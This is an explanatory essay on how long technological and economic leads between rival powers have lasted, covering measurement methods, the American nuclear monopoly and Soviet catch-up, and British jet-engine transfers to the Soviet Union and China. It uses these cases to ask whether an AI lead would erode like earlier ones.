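# How long technological and economic leads between rival powers have lasted, and whether AI could change the pattern

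## What a lead is and how its length is measured

A power has a lead over a rival when it has a capability or level of output that the rival lacks. Britain had a lead in mechanised industry for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States has had leads since 1945 in nuclear weapons, jet engines, computing and total production. Most leads shrank, some within a few years, and historians, economists and defence analysts still disagree about why.

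Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the disagreement matter in practice. RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of what an early lead in artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would mean. On the first view, the technology would spread as earlier ones did. Rivals would invest and imitate, and the early advantage would erode, though how quickly is uncertain. On the second, the technology differs from earlier ones in ways that could let the leader entrench its position permanently. Earlier leads provide much of the available evidence, but their lengths are hard to compare because "lead" can mean at least three different quantities.

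### Three measures that can disagree

The time lead is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and a follower reaching it. For the follower, it is a lag. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is at one moment, measured as a ratio or a difference in scores. A country's share of world output is its production as a percentage of the world total, with currencies converted either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels. The share reflects size more than quality, and it depends on every other country's output as well as the rival's.

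These measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the speed of country A's best computers doubles every four years and country B trails by eight years. A's machines are then four times as fast as B's. A generation later, the speed doubles every year and B trails by only three years, but A's machines are now eight times as fast as B's. Meanwhile, several other countries have industrialised, and A's share of world output has fallen from 40% to 30%.

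B's engineers have cut their delay by more than half and can fairly say that they are catching up, even though A's generals can fairly say that their advantage has doubled. A's share may have fallen for reasons unrelated to B.

### From years to multiples

Simple algebra links the first two measures. If the frontier (the best technology or highest productivity reached anywhere) grows at a constant rate g, its level at time t is proportional to exp(gt). A follower T years behind is at the frontier's level from time t − T, which is proportional to exp(g(t − T)). The leader's level is therefore exp(gT) times the follower's at any time t. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, use a model with the same core, in which the productivity of the newest equipment grows exponentially and a country's adoption lag is its distance from the frontier.

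If a technology improves by 2% a year, about the long-run growth rate of American labour productivity, a two-year lead makes the leader's version about 4% better, which few people would notice. If the technology doubles in performance every six months, it doubles four times in two years, so the leader's version is 16 times as good.

| Growth of the frontier | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 10 years |
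|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 10% a year | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 1.2 | 2 | 32 |
| Doubling every 6 months | 2 | 16 | about 1 million |

Conversely, an advantage of a factor R corresponds to a lag of ln(R)/g years, so a twofold advantage is a lag of 35 years at 2% growth and six months at the fastest rate in the table. We therefore can't tell much about the size of an advantage from a lag in years without knowing how fast the field was advancing.

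All of this assumes that g is constant. When the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of years behind and still fall further behind in level. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to the Tour de France, where a rider thirty seconds behind falls further back in metres once the leader starts downhill. It also gives the example of Mali, where income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the products of the Industrial Revolution did eventually arrive there. If growth accelerated indefinitely, the gap would keep widening, which is one of the arguments in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of a fixed lag. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the Coefficient Giving essay,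 objected that many followers never completed the leader's path, and no single T describes the delay for those countries.

The lag can also shrink while the ratio stays the same. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, measured how many years had passed since the United States last had the income per head that another country had reached. China's income per head in 2000 matched the American level of 1894, a lag of 106 years. Ireland cut its lag from 56 years in 1950 to 13 in 2000, while Argentina's grew from 16 to 59. Across 138 countries, those furthest behind in 1950 tended to cut their lags the most. Yet studies of income levels over similar periods had found no general narrowing of the gaps between countries.

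Both findings can be true because a lag compares the follower with the leader's past. Suppose a country's income is growing at 2% a year, and the United States was growing at 1% when it had that income. The country's income grows about as much in one year as American income did in two, so its lag falls by a year every year. But if the United States is now also growing at 2%, the ratio between the two incomes stays the same. A shrinking lag is therefore good evidence that development is faster than it used to be, but weaker evidence that the leader's advantage is going away.

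Some measures of technology rise by a steady amount each year instead of multiplying. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The gap on this index is a difference in points, equal to the yearly gain times the lag in years, and the ratio of two scores means very little. This conversion is rough in practice. In 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, an average of four months or 8 points behind the best closed ones, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Part of the reason is probably that new models arrive in jumps. A new best closed model widens the gap in points at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

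### Which milestone?

A lead in time has to be measured at some milestone, and the choice of milestone can change the result severalfold. In another invented case, A flies a prototype jet fighter two years before B. B has trouble with production, so A's first squadron enters service five years before B's, and A has its thousandth aircraft nine years before B does. B's fighters never perform as well as A's newest ones. A's lead is two, five or nine years depending on which of these milestones is used, and it has not ended if B must match the performance of A's newest fighters.

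The last of those answers, equal quality, is a moving target because the leader can keep improving. A determined follower will usually reach a fixed target, such as a prototype or a thousandth aircraft, eventually, but it can advance for decades without matching the leader's quality. Much disagreement about whether a rival "caught up" seems to come from one side using a fixed target and the other a moving one.

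Analysts of military technology have tried to make the milestone less arbitrary. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, dated aircraft turbine engines by when each passed a formal 150-hour qualification test, so the date reflects demonstrated performance. Perry (1973), in *Comparisons of Soviet and U.S. Technology*, had already used turbine engines to gauge how advanced Soviet technology was. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*, related the first-flight dates of American and Soviet or Russian jet fighters to their characteristics, so that better performance implies a later expected date. By this method, American fighters were about two years ahead on average over the jet era, and about 20 years ahead once the F-22 arrived.

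The second number comes from a fitted trend, and nobody has observed a 20-year wait. The method also assumes that the chosen characteristics capture what matters about an aircraft. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) tried the approach on milling machines, airliners and turbine engines and concluded that it was unreliable because too many relevant variables were missing.

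For civilian technologies, the main choice is whether to measure when a country first had a technology or when it used it widely. The economist David Weil argued that technology could not explain most of India's income gap with the United States. If it did, at 2% growth, Indian producers would be a century behind, yet they had computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that it also matters how many computers and phones a country has. They measured a country's lag by how long ago the United States last used a technology as intensively. By this measure, Uruguay's electricity production per head in 1990 was 41 years behind, although Uruguay had had electricity for far longer than one might infer from that figure.

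The same distinction matters between rivals. The CIA's declassified assessment *Longer Leadtimes* distinguished importing a Western machine into the Soviet Union from spreading its technology through the Soviet economy. Importing a machine could save its user time, but Soviet engineers seldom began work on a domestic version until the import was running in a prototype factory, so the technology might have spread faster had they developed it themselves. Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a military innovation takes organisational capacity as well as money, because armed forces may have to change how they recruit, train and operate.

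AI models pose a smaller technical problem. Laboratories release them at intervals, so a follower's score rarely equals that of any earlier frontier model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways round this. Counting from the nearest frontier model above the follower's score understates the lag, and counting from the nearest one below overstates it. The blogger prefers the third method, which fits smooth lines to both series. For each day, Epoch AI instead takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. On data to December 2025, the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

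### Monopoly, catching up and overtaking

A monopoly is the period in which only one power has a technology. It is a time lead measured at the earliest possible milestone, and its end is usually easy to date. The American atomic monopoly, for example, ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. The lead may last longer than the monopoly, because a follower with one working example may be years from having a useful number of them, and the leader has probably advanced further in the meantime. The length of a monopoly is therefore often a lower bound on the length of the lead.

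Catching up also differs from overtaking. A follower catches up when it draws level with the leader, and overtakes when it takes the lead. Copying explains catching up much more easily than overtaking, because there is nothing left to copy at the frontier. A follower can more easily overtake the leader in how widely it uses a technology. In 2002, according to Comin and colleagues, 32 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per head than the United States. Their method records a lag of zero for these countries, so a table of the lags cannot show how far ahead they were. The later *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, estimates the use of fourth-generation mobile networks outside the advanced economies at 135% of the advanced level, after allowing for later arrival.

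Whether a rival has overtaken the leader can depend on the measure used. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap between American and Chinese models was "effectively closed". It also reported that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025 and that the top American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. On Epoch AI's index, however, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

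### How a lead wears away

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who have it to others, happens through several channels. Trade lets a follower buy machines that it cannot yet make. Skilled people migrate, or a follower hires them. In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, Markevich and Santavirta study the Soviet First Five-Year Plan, when Western know-how arrived through technical assistance agreements and contracts with specialists. Publications can help a follower even in secretive fields. Carrigan notes in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) that Iraqi centrifuge engineers drew on specifications in a 1960 report. A follower can also copy a finished product by working out how to make it. Espionage can supply the design itself, as when Soviet spies stole American documents on the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

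A lead can also erode without any transfer from the leader's laboratories. The follower may solve the same problem independently, perhaps helped by knowing that a solution exists. It may also grow faster from a low base, because adopting existing methods is usually quicker than inventing new ones. Economists call this catch-up growth, and their models differ on whether it ever closes the gap completely.

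Diffusion is slower when a technology depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice rather than from drawings, samples or documents. Carrigan gives the example of Iran, whose engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but whose machines kept destroying themselves. Technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work before finding the cause. Carrigan also found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, and commonly sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories.

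Leaders can also lose tacit knowledge. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the practical skill of building nuclear weapons could disappear if nobody used it.

Scholars disagree about how much all this slows a modern follower. Many in international relations assume an "advantage of backwardness", in which followers close military gaps fairly cheaply by free riding on the leader's research. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this is no longer true of advanced weapons. In its account, Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to match American jet fighters because the technology has become much more complex. If this is right, lags from before 1914 may be a poor guide to leads in advanced weapons now.

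### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories are the best source for dates and for tracing how a particular technology reached a rival, such as through a stolen drawing or a hired engineer. But people tend to write them about famous races, so they are a poor guide to how often leads last. Datasets that apply one definition to many technologies are better for estimating typical lags, though many of the followers in them are poor countries, and a rival with a large research budget would presumably follow faster. National accounts cover whole economies over long periods, but they show only how output shares moved, not why.

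Causes are easier to identify in natural experiments, where a blockade, a treaty or an intelligence operation opened or closed one channel and left others alone, but each result comes from one place and period. Economists can use growth theory to work out what would follow from stated assumptions about imitation and research, including assumptions that no past economy has met, and can test some of them with cross-country data. Direct measurements of AI cover the technology at issue, but Epoch AI's index begins in January 2023, too recently to contain a decade-long lead.

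## Nuclear weapons: the American monopoly and the arsenals that followed

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Few technological leads can be dated so exactly, but the American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union ranges from nine months to 16 years, depending on the milestone.

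Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964, about seven, 15 and 19 years after the United States. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, was a joint effort with Britain and Canada. Members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, so it is a little surprising that Britain finished three years after the Soviet Union. How much a government would spend on a bomb seems to have mattered more than knowing how to build one.

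### The hydrogen bomb and the choice of milestone

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. In November 1952 the United States tested one with a yield of ten megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT and about 500 times the yield of the first Soviet atomic bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton device called the "layer cake", which had layers of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and fusion fuel. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that the yield of this design could not be increased indefinitely. In the two-stage American design, an atomic explosion compressed a separate charge of fusion fuel, and designers could make such a bomb almost as powerful as they liked. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage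 bomb, with a yield of 1.6 megatons, in November 1955.

The Soviet lag was therefore about nine months if the layer cake counts as a hydrogen bomb, and about 36 months if only a two-stage bomb does. The better date for when the Soviet Union could destroy a large city with one bomb is probably 1953, but Soviet designers had not caught up with American ones until 1955.

Both lags are shorter than the one for the atomic bomb, but the American head start was also much smaller. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear programme, did nothing. When President Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme at the end of January 1950, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

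### Three decades to parity in numbers

Matching an arsenal is much harder than making one bomb. The table below compares official American stockpile counts with estimates of the Soviet stockpile. The American counts come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet estimates are by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who wrote the Nuclear Notebook series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reposted them as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. For each Soviet total, the last column gives the number of years since the American stockpile first reached that size.

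| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | American warheads per Soviet one | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 4 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5 | 8 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 0.96 | 16 |

The American advantage in warheads fell from a ratio of 170 to one to parity, while the Soviet lag in years quadrupled. Both changes resulted from the pattern of the American build-up. American factories made warheads rapidly in the late 1950s, and more than 7,000 in 1960 alone, but the stockpile then levelled off, peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and shrank. The Soviet stockpile grew more slowly but kept growing, to an estimated 45,000 in 1986. Because American growth had stopped, the Soviet Union could draw level in numbers even though it reached that stockpile size 16 years after the United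 States had.

Parity came 29 years after the first Soviet test, but for part of that time the Soviet government was not trying to match the American total. Holloway says that it decided to do so only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because Soviet leaders thought the United States would not treat them as equals otherwise. The Soviet Union also fell behind in deploying intercontinental missiles, apparently by choice. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that rested on mistaken intelligence, it tested one in August 1957, 15 months before the first successful American test. American analysts then expected it to deploy hundreds within a few years, but a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about 40. Britain, France and China never tried to match the superpowers, and by the Notebook's estimates each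 had between 200 and 350 warheads in 1978.

The Soviet figures deserve some caution. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports that Russia has released very little information about its stockpile. The early American figures in Kristensen and Norris's older table also turned out to be well off, with 110 warheads listed for 1948 against an official count of 50. Even a large error in the Soviet figures, though, would not much change the date when the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one. It would be 1977 if every Soviet figure were a fifth higher, and 1981 if every one were a fifth lower.

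Warhead counts also leave out the weapons' power, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns. Between 1953 and 1957 the number of American weapons rose almost fivefold, from 1,169 to 5,543. Their combined yield rose about 240-fold, from 73 megatons to over 17,500, because the arsenal now included hydrogen bombs.

### What set the pace of the Soviet programme

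Soviet physics was strong enough for bomb research before the war. In 1941 two Leningrad physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile uranium. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper as the starting point for their memorandum, which persuaded the British government to look into a bomb. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped nearly all of the Soviet research. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it probably still employed no more than 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin made it the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

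From then on, the Soviet programme took four years to produce a bomb, compared with about three and a half for the Manhattan Project. Reviewing Holloway's history of the programme in The New York Review of Books, Peierls pointed out that the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, almost exactly four years after the first American one. The first Soviet bomb was also four years behind. So most of the lag was there at the start, and Soviet engineers took about as long as the Americans to get from the reactor to the bomb, even though they had a description of the American design.

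The Soviet project's first shortage was uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and Gordin judges that this significantly hampered the Soviet project. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet occupation. But a Soviet search party found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 the Soviet side learned of large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in its own zone of Germany. The American monopoly covered only known deposits, and hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because its main use was as a yellow pigment.

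The programme next needed reactors to turn uranium into plutonium, works to extract the plutonium, and plants to enrich uranium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The plutonium reactor did not start until June 1948, and its engineers had to shut it down for a time to deal with faults. The enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The test of August 1949 was about two years behind Kurchatov's original schedule, although it seemed shockingly early in Washington.

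Forced mobilisation made even this pace possible. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the European part of the country, but in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951: about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union, over 200,000 in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and production plants. Many of the miners and builders were prisoners. Gordin adds that Stalin could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and deprive the civilian economy of resources without facing unrest, and that physics was the only part of the work that terror could not speed up.

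### What the spies contributed

Soviet agents began reporting on the bomb in 1941, when one in London passed on the British government's secret finding that a bomb was feasible. Beria suspected a trap, and the Soviets did not act on the report for about a year. The most valuable material came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team there, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a technician, also passed on information from Los Alamos. Alan Nunn May, who worked in Canada, handed over a small sample of enriched uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

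Holloway believes the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved one to two years, though Holloway's later date would make it closer to three. *Are you really in a race?* goes further and credits the four-year catch-up to "immense espionage" alone. That is hard to reconcile with Holloway's dates, which imply that catching up without spies would have taken six or seven years and that espionage cut this time by perhaps a third.

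Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time that spying saved the Soviet Union is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the reports and redid all of the work themselves. Most of the effort of making a bomb also goes into producing the fissile material. Spies supplied some information about that, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of it. If the bomb design was finished before the plutonium was ready in 1949, having the design earlier would have saved no time.

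However, one piece of information from Fuchs could plausibly have saved the Soviet program a year or two on its own. He reported that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which would ruin a simple bomb that fires two pieces of the metal together. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion instead, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. Soviet physicists could not have measured this splitting until their own reactors had made some plutonium. Without Fuchs, they would presumably have found the problem in 1947 or later and started on implosion only then.

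The hydrogen bomb is a rough test of how much a clever follower needed spies. In 1948 Fuchs passed on the American ideas of 1946, and Beria's organisation gave them to a group under Zeldovich but not to a second group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. The ideas were misleading, and Sakharov came up with the layer cake design without them. Holloway finds no sign that intelligence supplied the two-stage design either. In November 1955 the programme's leaders wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, though the size of the American explosions made them think so. Soviet physicists thus closed the second gap without a usable blueprint, in three years at most. They did know that the United States was working on the problem and, by 1954, that it had succeeded.

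After 1945 many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb would work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein explains that this is right if the purpose of secrecy is to keep a monopoly forever, because physicists everywhere can discover the same physics. Groves and the better-informed generals wanted only to delay rivals. They expected other countries to succeed eventually, but thought that rediscovering hundreds of industrial tricks would take them time and money. Based on the figures above, the leaks may have shortened the American monopoly by a couple of years, which the generals would have considered a serious loss.

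### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Hardly anyone in the United States expected the Soviet test to come when it did. Gordin has collected predictions from the CIA, from politicians such as Senator Arthur Vandenberg, and from people who had worked on the American bomb, including Groves and the physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Arthur Compton.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
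|---|---|---|
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely the latter |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Nearly all predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were too late, and people with more access to secrets were often further off. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Eleven months before the first Soviet test, the CIA estimated that a Soviet bomb was probably almost five years away.

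Groves's error is the most instructive, because much of his reasoning was sound. He knew how hard the plants were to build, and he knew about the uranium monopoly, which was so secret that most other forecasters had never heard of it. The obstacles he foresaw were the ones that slowed the Soviet programme most. But he assumed that a ruined country would make a roughly normal effort, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and rated them highly. They also came closer to the true date partly because they tended to see the bomb as mainly a physics problem and overlooked the obstacles that Groves saw. This does not show that outsiders forecast better in general, since Vandenberg, who had far less information than Groves, predicted a date two years too early.

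Institutional interests and a lack of evidence also made American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb less reliable. The Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, favoured early dates, and the Navy, which feared obsolescence, favoured late ones. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and forecasters had only two precedents, the American success and the German failure.

Many forecasters also did not say which event they were predicting. "Five years" might mean five years to a working reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or a bomber that could reach America, and people kept giving that figure in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Many gave the same number for different reasons, and often for different milestones, so there was less consensus than there appeared to be.

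### Why the monopoly gave so little control

The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union more compliant. Its negotiators took a hard line on Germany and Eastern Europe, and in mid-1948 Soviet forces blockaded Berlin. In Holloway's account, Stalin wanted to get a bomb as quickly as possible and, in the meantime, to stop the United States from getting any political benefit from its own. He thought giving way once would invite more threats. He also believed that the United States, which was tired of war and sending its soldiers home, would not attack soon.

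The small size of the American arsenal gave him some grounds for confidence. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In April 1947 it probably had parts for only about seven, and none was fully assembled. Its first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the monopoly ended. Fuchs had told Moscow how small the numbers were. The American government never worked out a clear strategy for winning concessions with the bomb, and the two governments did not discuss the substance of the matter between Hiroshima and June 1946.

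Some people thought the United States should fight the Soviet Union before the American monopoly ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to RAND from 1948, expected a nuclear war once the Soviet Union had an arsenal and concluded that it would be better to strike first. Few people would defend that proposal now, but it is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that a bolder or more ruthless leader could have used the monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. This might not have required conquering the Soviet Union. An ultimatum demanding inspections, backed by a threat to drop a few atomic bombs each month until Stalin agreed, might have been enough. Soviet leaders seem to have taken the danger seriously. Gordin writes that it suited them to hint in 1947 that they already had the bomb, to deter an attack, and to say nothing after their 1949 test, in case the news provoked an attack before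 they had a stockpile.

The small stockpile is also weaker evidence against this view than it looks, because it partly reflected American priorities. The United States built four weapons in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Better designs explain some of the increase, but a government that meant to exploit its monopoly could probably have had a hundred bombs at least a year earlier.

During the monopoly, American planners did not know where most of the Soviet nuclear plants were, and their slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to get past Soviet fighters to reach them. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe, and the regime had just survived losses far greater than a few dozen Hiroshima-type bombs could inflict. Holloway recalls a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that even the roughly 1,000 fission bombs of 1953 would not have won a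 war against the Soviet Union, but that by 1957 American hydrogen bombs could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. If that is right, the American advantage became overwhelming only several years after the monopoly had ended, when the Soviet Union could retaliate with hundreds of warheads, at least against Europe.

An ultimatum in 1949 would have been more credible than one in 1946, but to have a large arsenal by then, Truman would have had to order it around 1947. The forecasts gave him little reason to hurry. Groves had told the Senate that the monopoly would probably last 15 or 20 years, and as late as September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb was probably almost five years away.

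## Jet engines: a short lead in the 1940s and a long one since

Soviet engineers copied a British jet engine while Soviet physicists were developing a nuclear bomb, and the engine took less time. The copy was in service with fighter squadrons by October 1949, less than three years after the first engines arrived from Britain. In 1975 China bought a licence to make another British engine, along with machinery and training, but took about 30 years to get it into production.

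### Britain, Germany and the United States

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas out at the back through a turbine that drives the compressor. Two men in their twenties came up with the idea separately. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, the British air force officer Frank Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930, and Hans von Ohain, a student at Göttingen, received his first in 1934. Whittle (1945) recalled that his company did not order its first experimental engine until June 1936. Von Ohain had an aircraft manufacturer behind him, and his engine flew in August 1939, 21 months before Whittle's. By the summer of 1944 both countries had jet fighters in service. Britain had led by about four years in patents and Germany by nearly two in flight, but neither had much of a lead in usable fighters.

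The United States was behind both Britain and Germany and caught up with British help. In October 1941 Britain flew a Whittle engine across the Atlantic, along with drawings and some of the people who had worked on it. A year later an American aircraft flew with General Electric's version of the engine. General Electric already had much of the necessary skill because it made turbochargers, whose turbines also spin in hot exhaust gas.

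### Fifty-five engines for the Soviet Union

The first Soviet jets used copies of captured German engines, which were too weak for the fighters the air force wanted. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy Nene and Derwent engines from Rolls-Royce, along with the right to manufacture them. Britain withheld the manufacturing rights but agreed to sell the engines. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* explains that Britain had large debts and needed Soviet timber, and that Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years.

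Accounts differ on how many engines Britain sold. The official figure in Hansard (1949), the record of parliamentary debates, is 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. Flight International printed 35 Nenes in its report of a later debate, but this looks like a slip, since Hansard has 25 for the same speech. Placha Hetman (2020), in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, gives 15 Nenes as one possible count, in a list of deliveries that starts in March 1947. But according to Hansard (1948), deliveries began in December 1946, so the list probably leaves out ten Nenes sent that winter. This would also fit the first Soviet order for 20 engines, if the other ten were the Derwents that left in March.

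The Soviet government had decided to copy both engines by February 1947. The hardest part to copy was the metal in the turbine blades. The Derwent's blades were made from a British nickel-chromium alloy that resisted creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. The Soviet substitute tolerated the heat but stretched. Placha Hetman reports that the factories rejected more than 30% of the blade castings, and that finished engines rarely ran for the intended 100 hours between overhauls. The first copies took 20,000 hours of labour each, but by March 1949, after one factory had built more than a hundred, each took about 4,700.

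The copied Nene went into the MiG-15 fighter, which first flew at the end of 1947 and appeared in the Korean War in November 1950. Early copies had substandard materials and imprecise tolerances, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*, but the aircraft still forced American B-29 bombers to fly only at night from November 1951. Soviet engineers also raised the engine's thrust by about a fifth. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing in 1951 that the engine was better than any American jet engine of the day.

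The minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, estimated that the sale gave away about two years of Britain's lead (Hansard, 1953). Two months later his deputy, A. R. W. Low, said that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and that by 1949 its lead in this type of engine was three years or less (Hansard, 1953). Both men were Conservatives criticising a Labour government's decision, so they had a reason to make the loss sound large. British knowledge of Soviet progress was also patchy, since Low could date the MiG-15 prototype only to July 1948, half a year after its first flight.

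The Labour MP George Wigg replied that the real secret was the "know-how", which nobody could get from a finished engine. The trouble with the blades shows that he was partly right, but the Soviets had evidently got enough of that know-how.

Later Soviet engines are a rough check on the two-year estimate. The Nene had a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards. Newer designs such as Rolls-Royce's Avon had axial compressors, which push air straight through rows of blades and are more efficient. In May 1954 Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial engines that seemed more powerful than the Avon, and which Soviet engineers had apparently developed without a Western sample. If they could do that by 1954, they could probably have built something as good as the Nene a few years earlier. Two years therefore seems plausible, although Soviet factory workers may have built the axial engines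 using skills they learned from making the Nene.

Bevin was right about copying, though a little optimistic, since the copy was in squadrons within three years. Rolls-Royce was also right that it could keep developing newer engines. By 1953, British manufacturers were already giving up centrifugal engines like the Nene (The Spectator, 1953). The two years still mattered a great deal, because if the MiG-15 had reached its squadrons in October 1951 instead of October 1949, the Korean War would already have been 16 months old.

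### Thirty years for the Spey

The Spey Mk 202, a 1960s engine that powered British Phantom fighters, was already ageing when China bought the licence, but it was still a generation ahead of what Chinese factories could make. Under the deal, the Xian Aero-Engine Company acquired lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, 2019).

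People expected production to start in about ten years, according to Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues in *Powering Proliferation*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. China announced in 2003 that it had certified its version, the WS-9, and Cheung and colleagues date serial production to the late 2000s. Holderness and colleagues say the production line first turned out homegrown engines in 2013. China thus took 28 to 38 years, depending on the milestone.

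Much of this was avoidable. Xian agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from British kits, because its managers thought they could take a few samples apart and copy them. Rolls-Royce's advisers were baffled, and said that workers would master the engine only by producing it in series. Xian did not let the advisers into the factory, so Chinese engineers visited them in their hotels to ask questions. The main Soviet factory copying the Derwent had built 559 engines by the end of 1949, and probably learned more from its own rejected blades than it could have from any sample engine.

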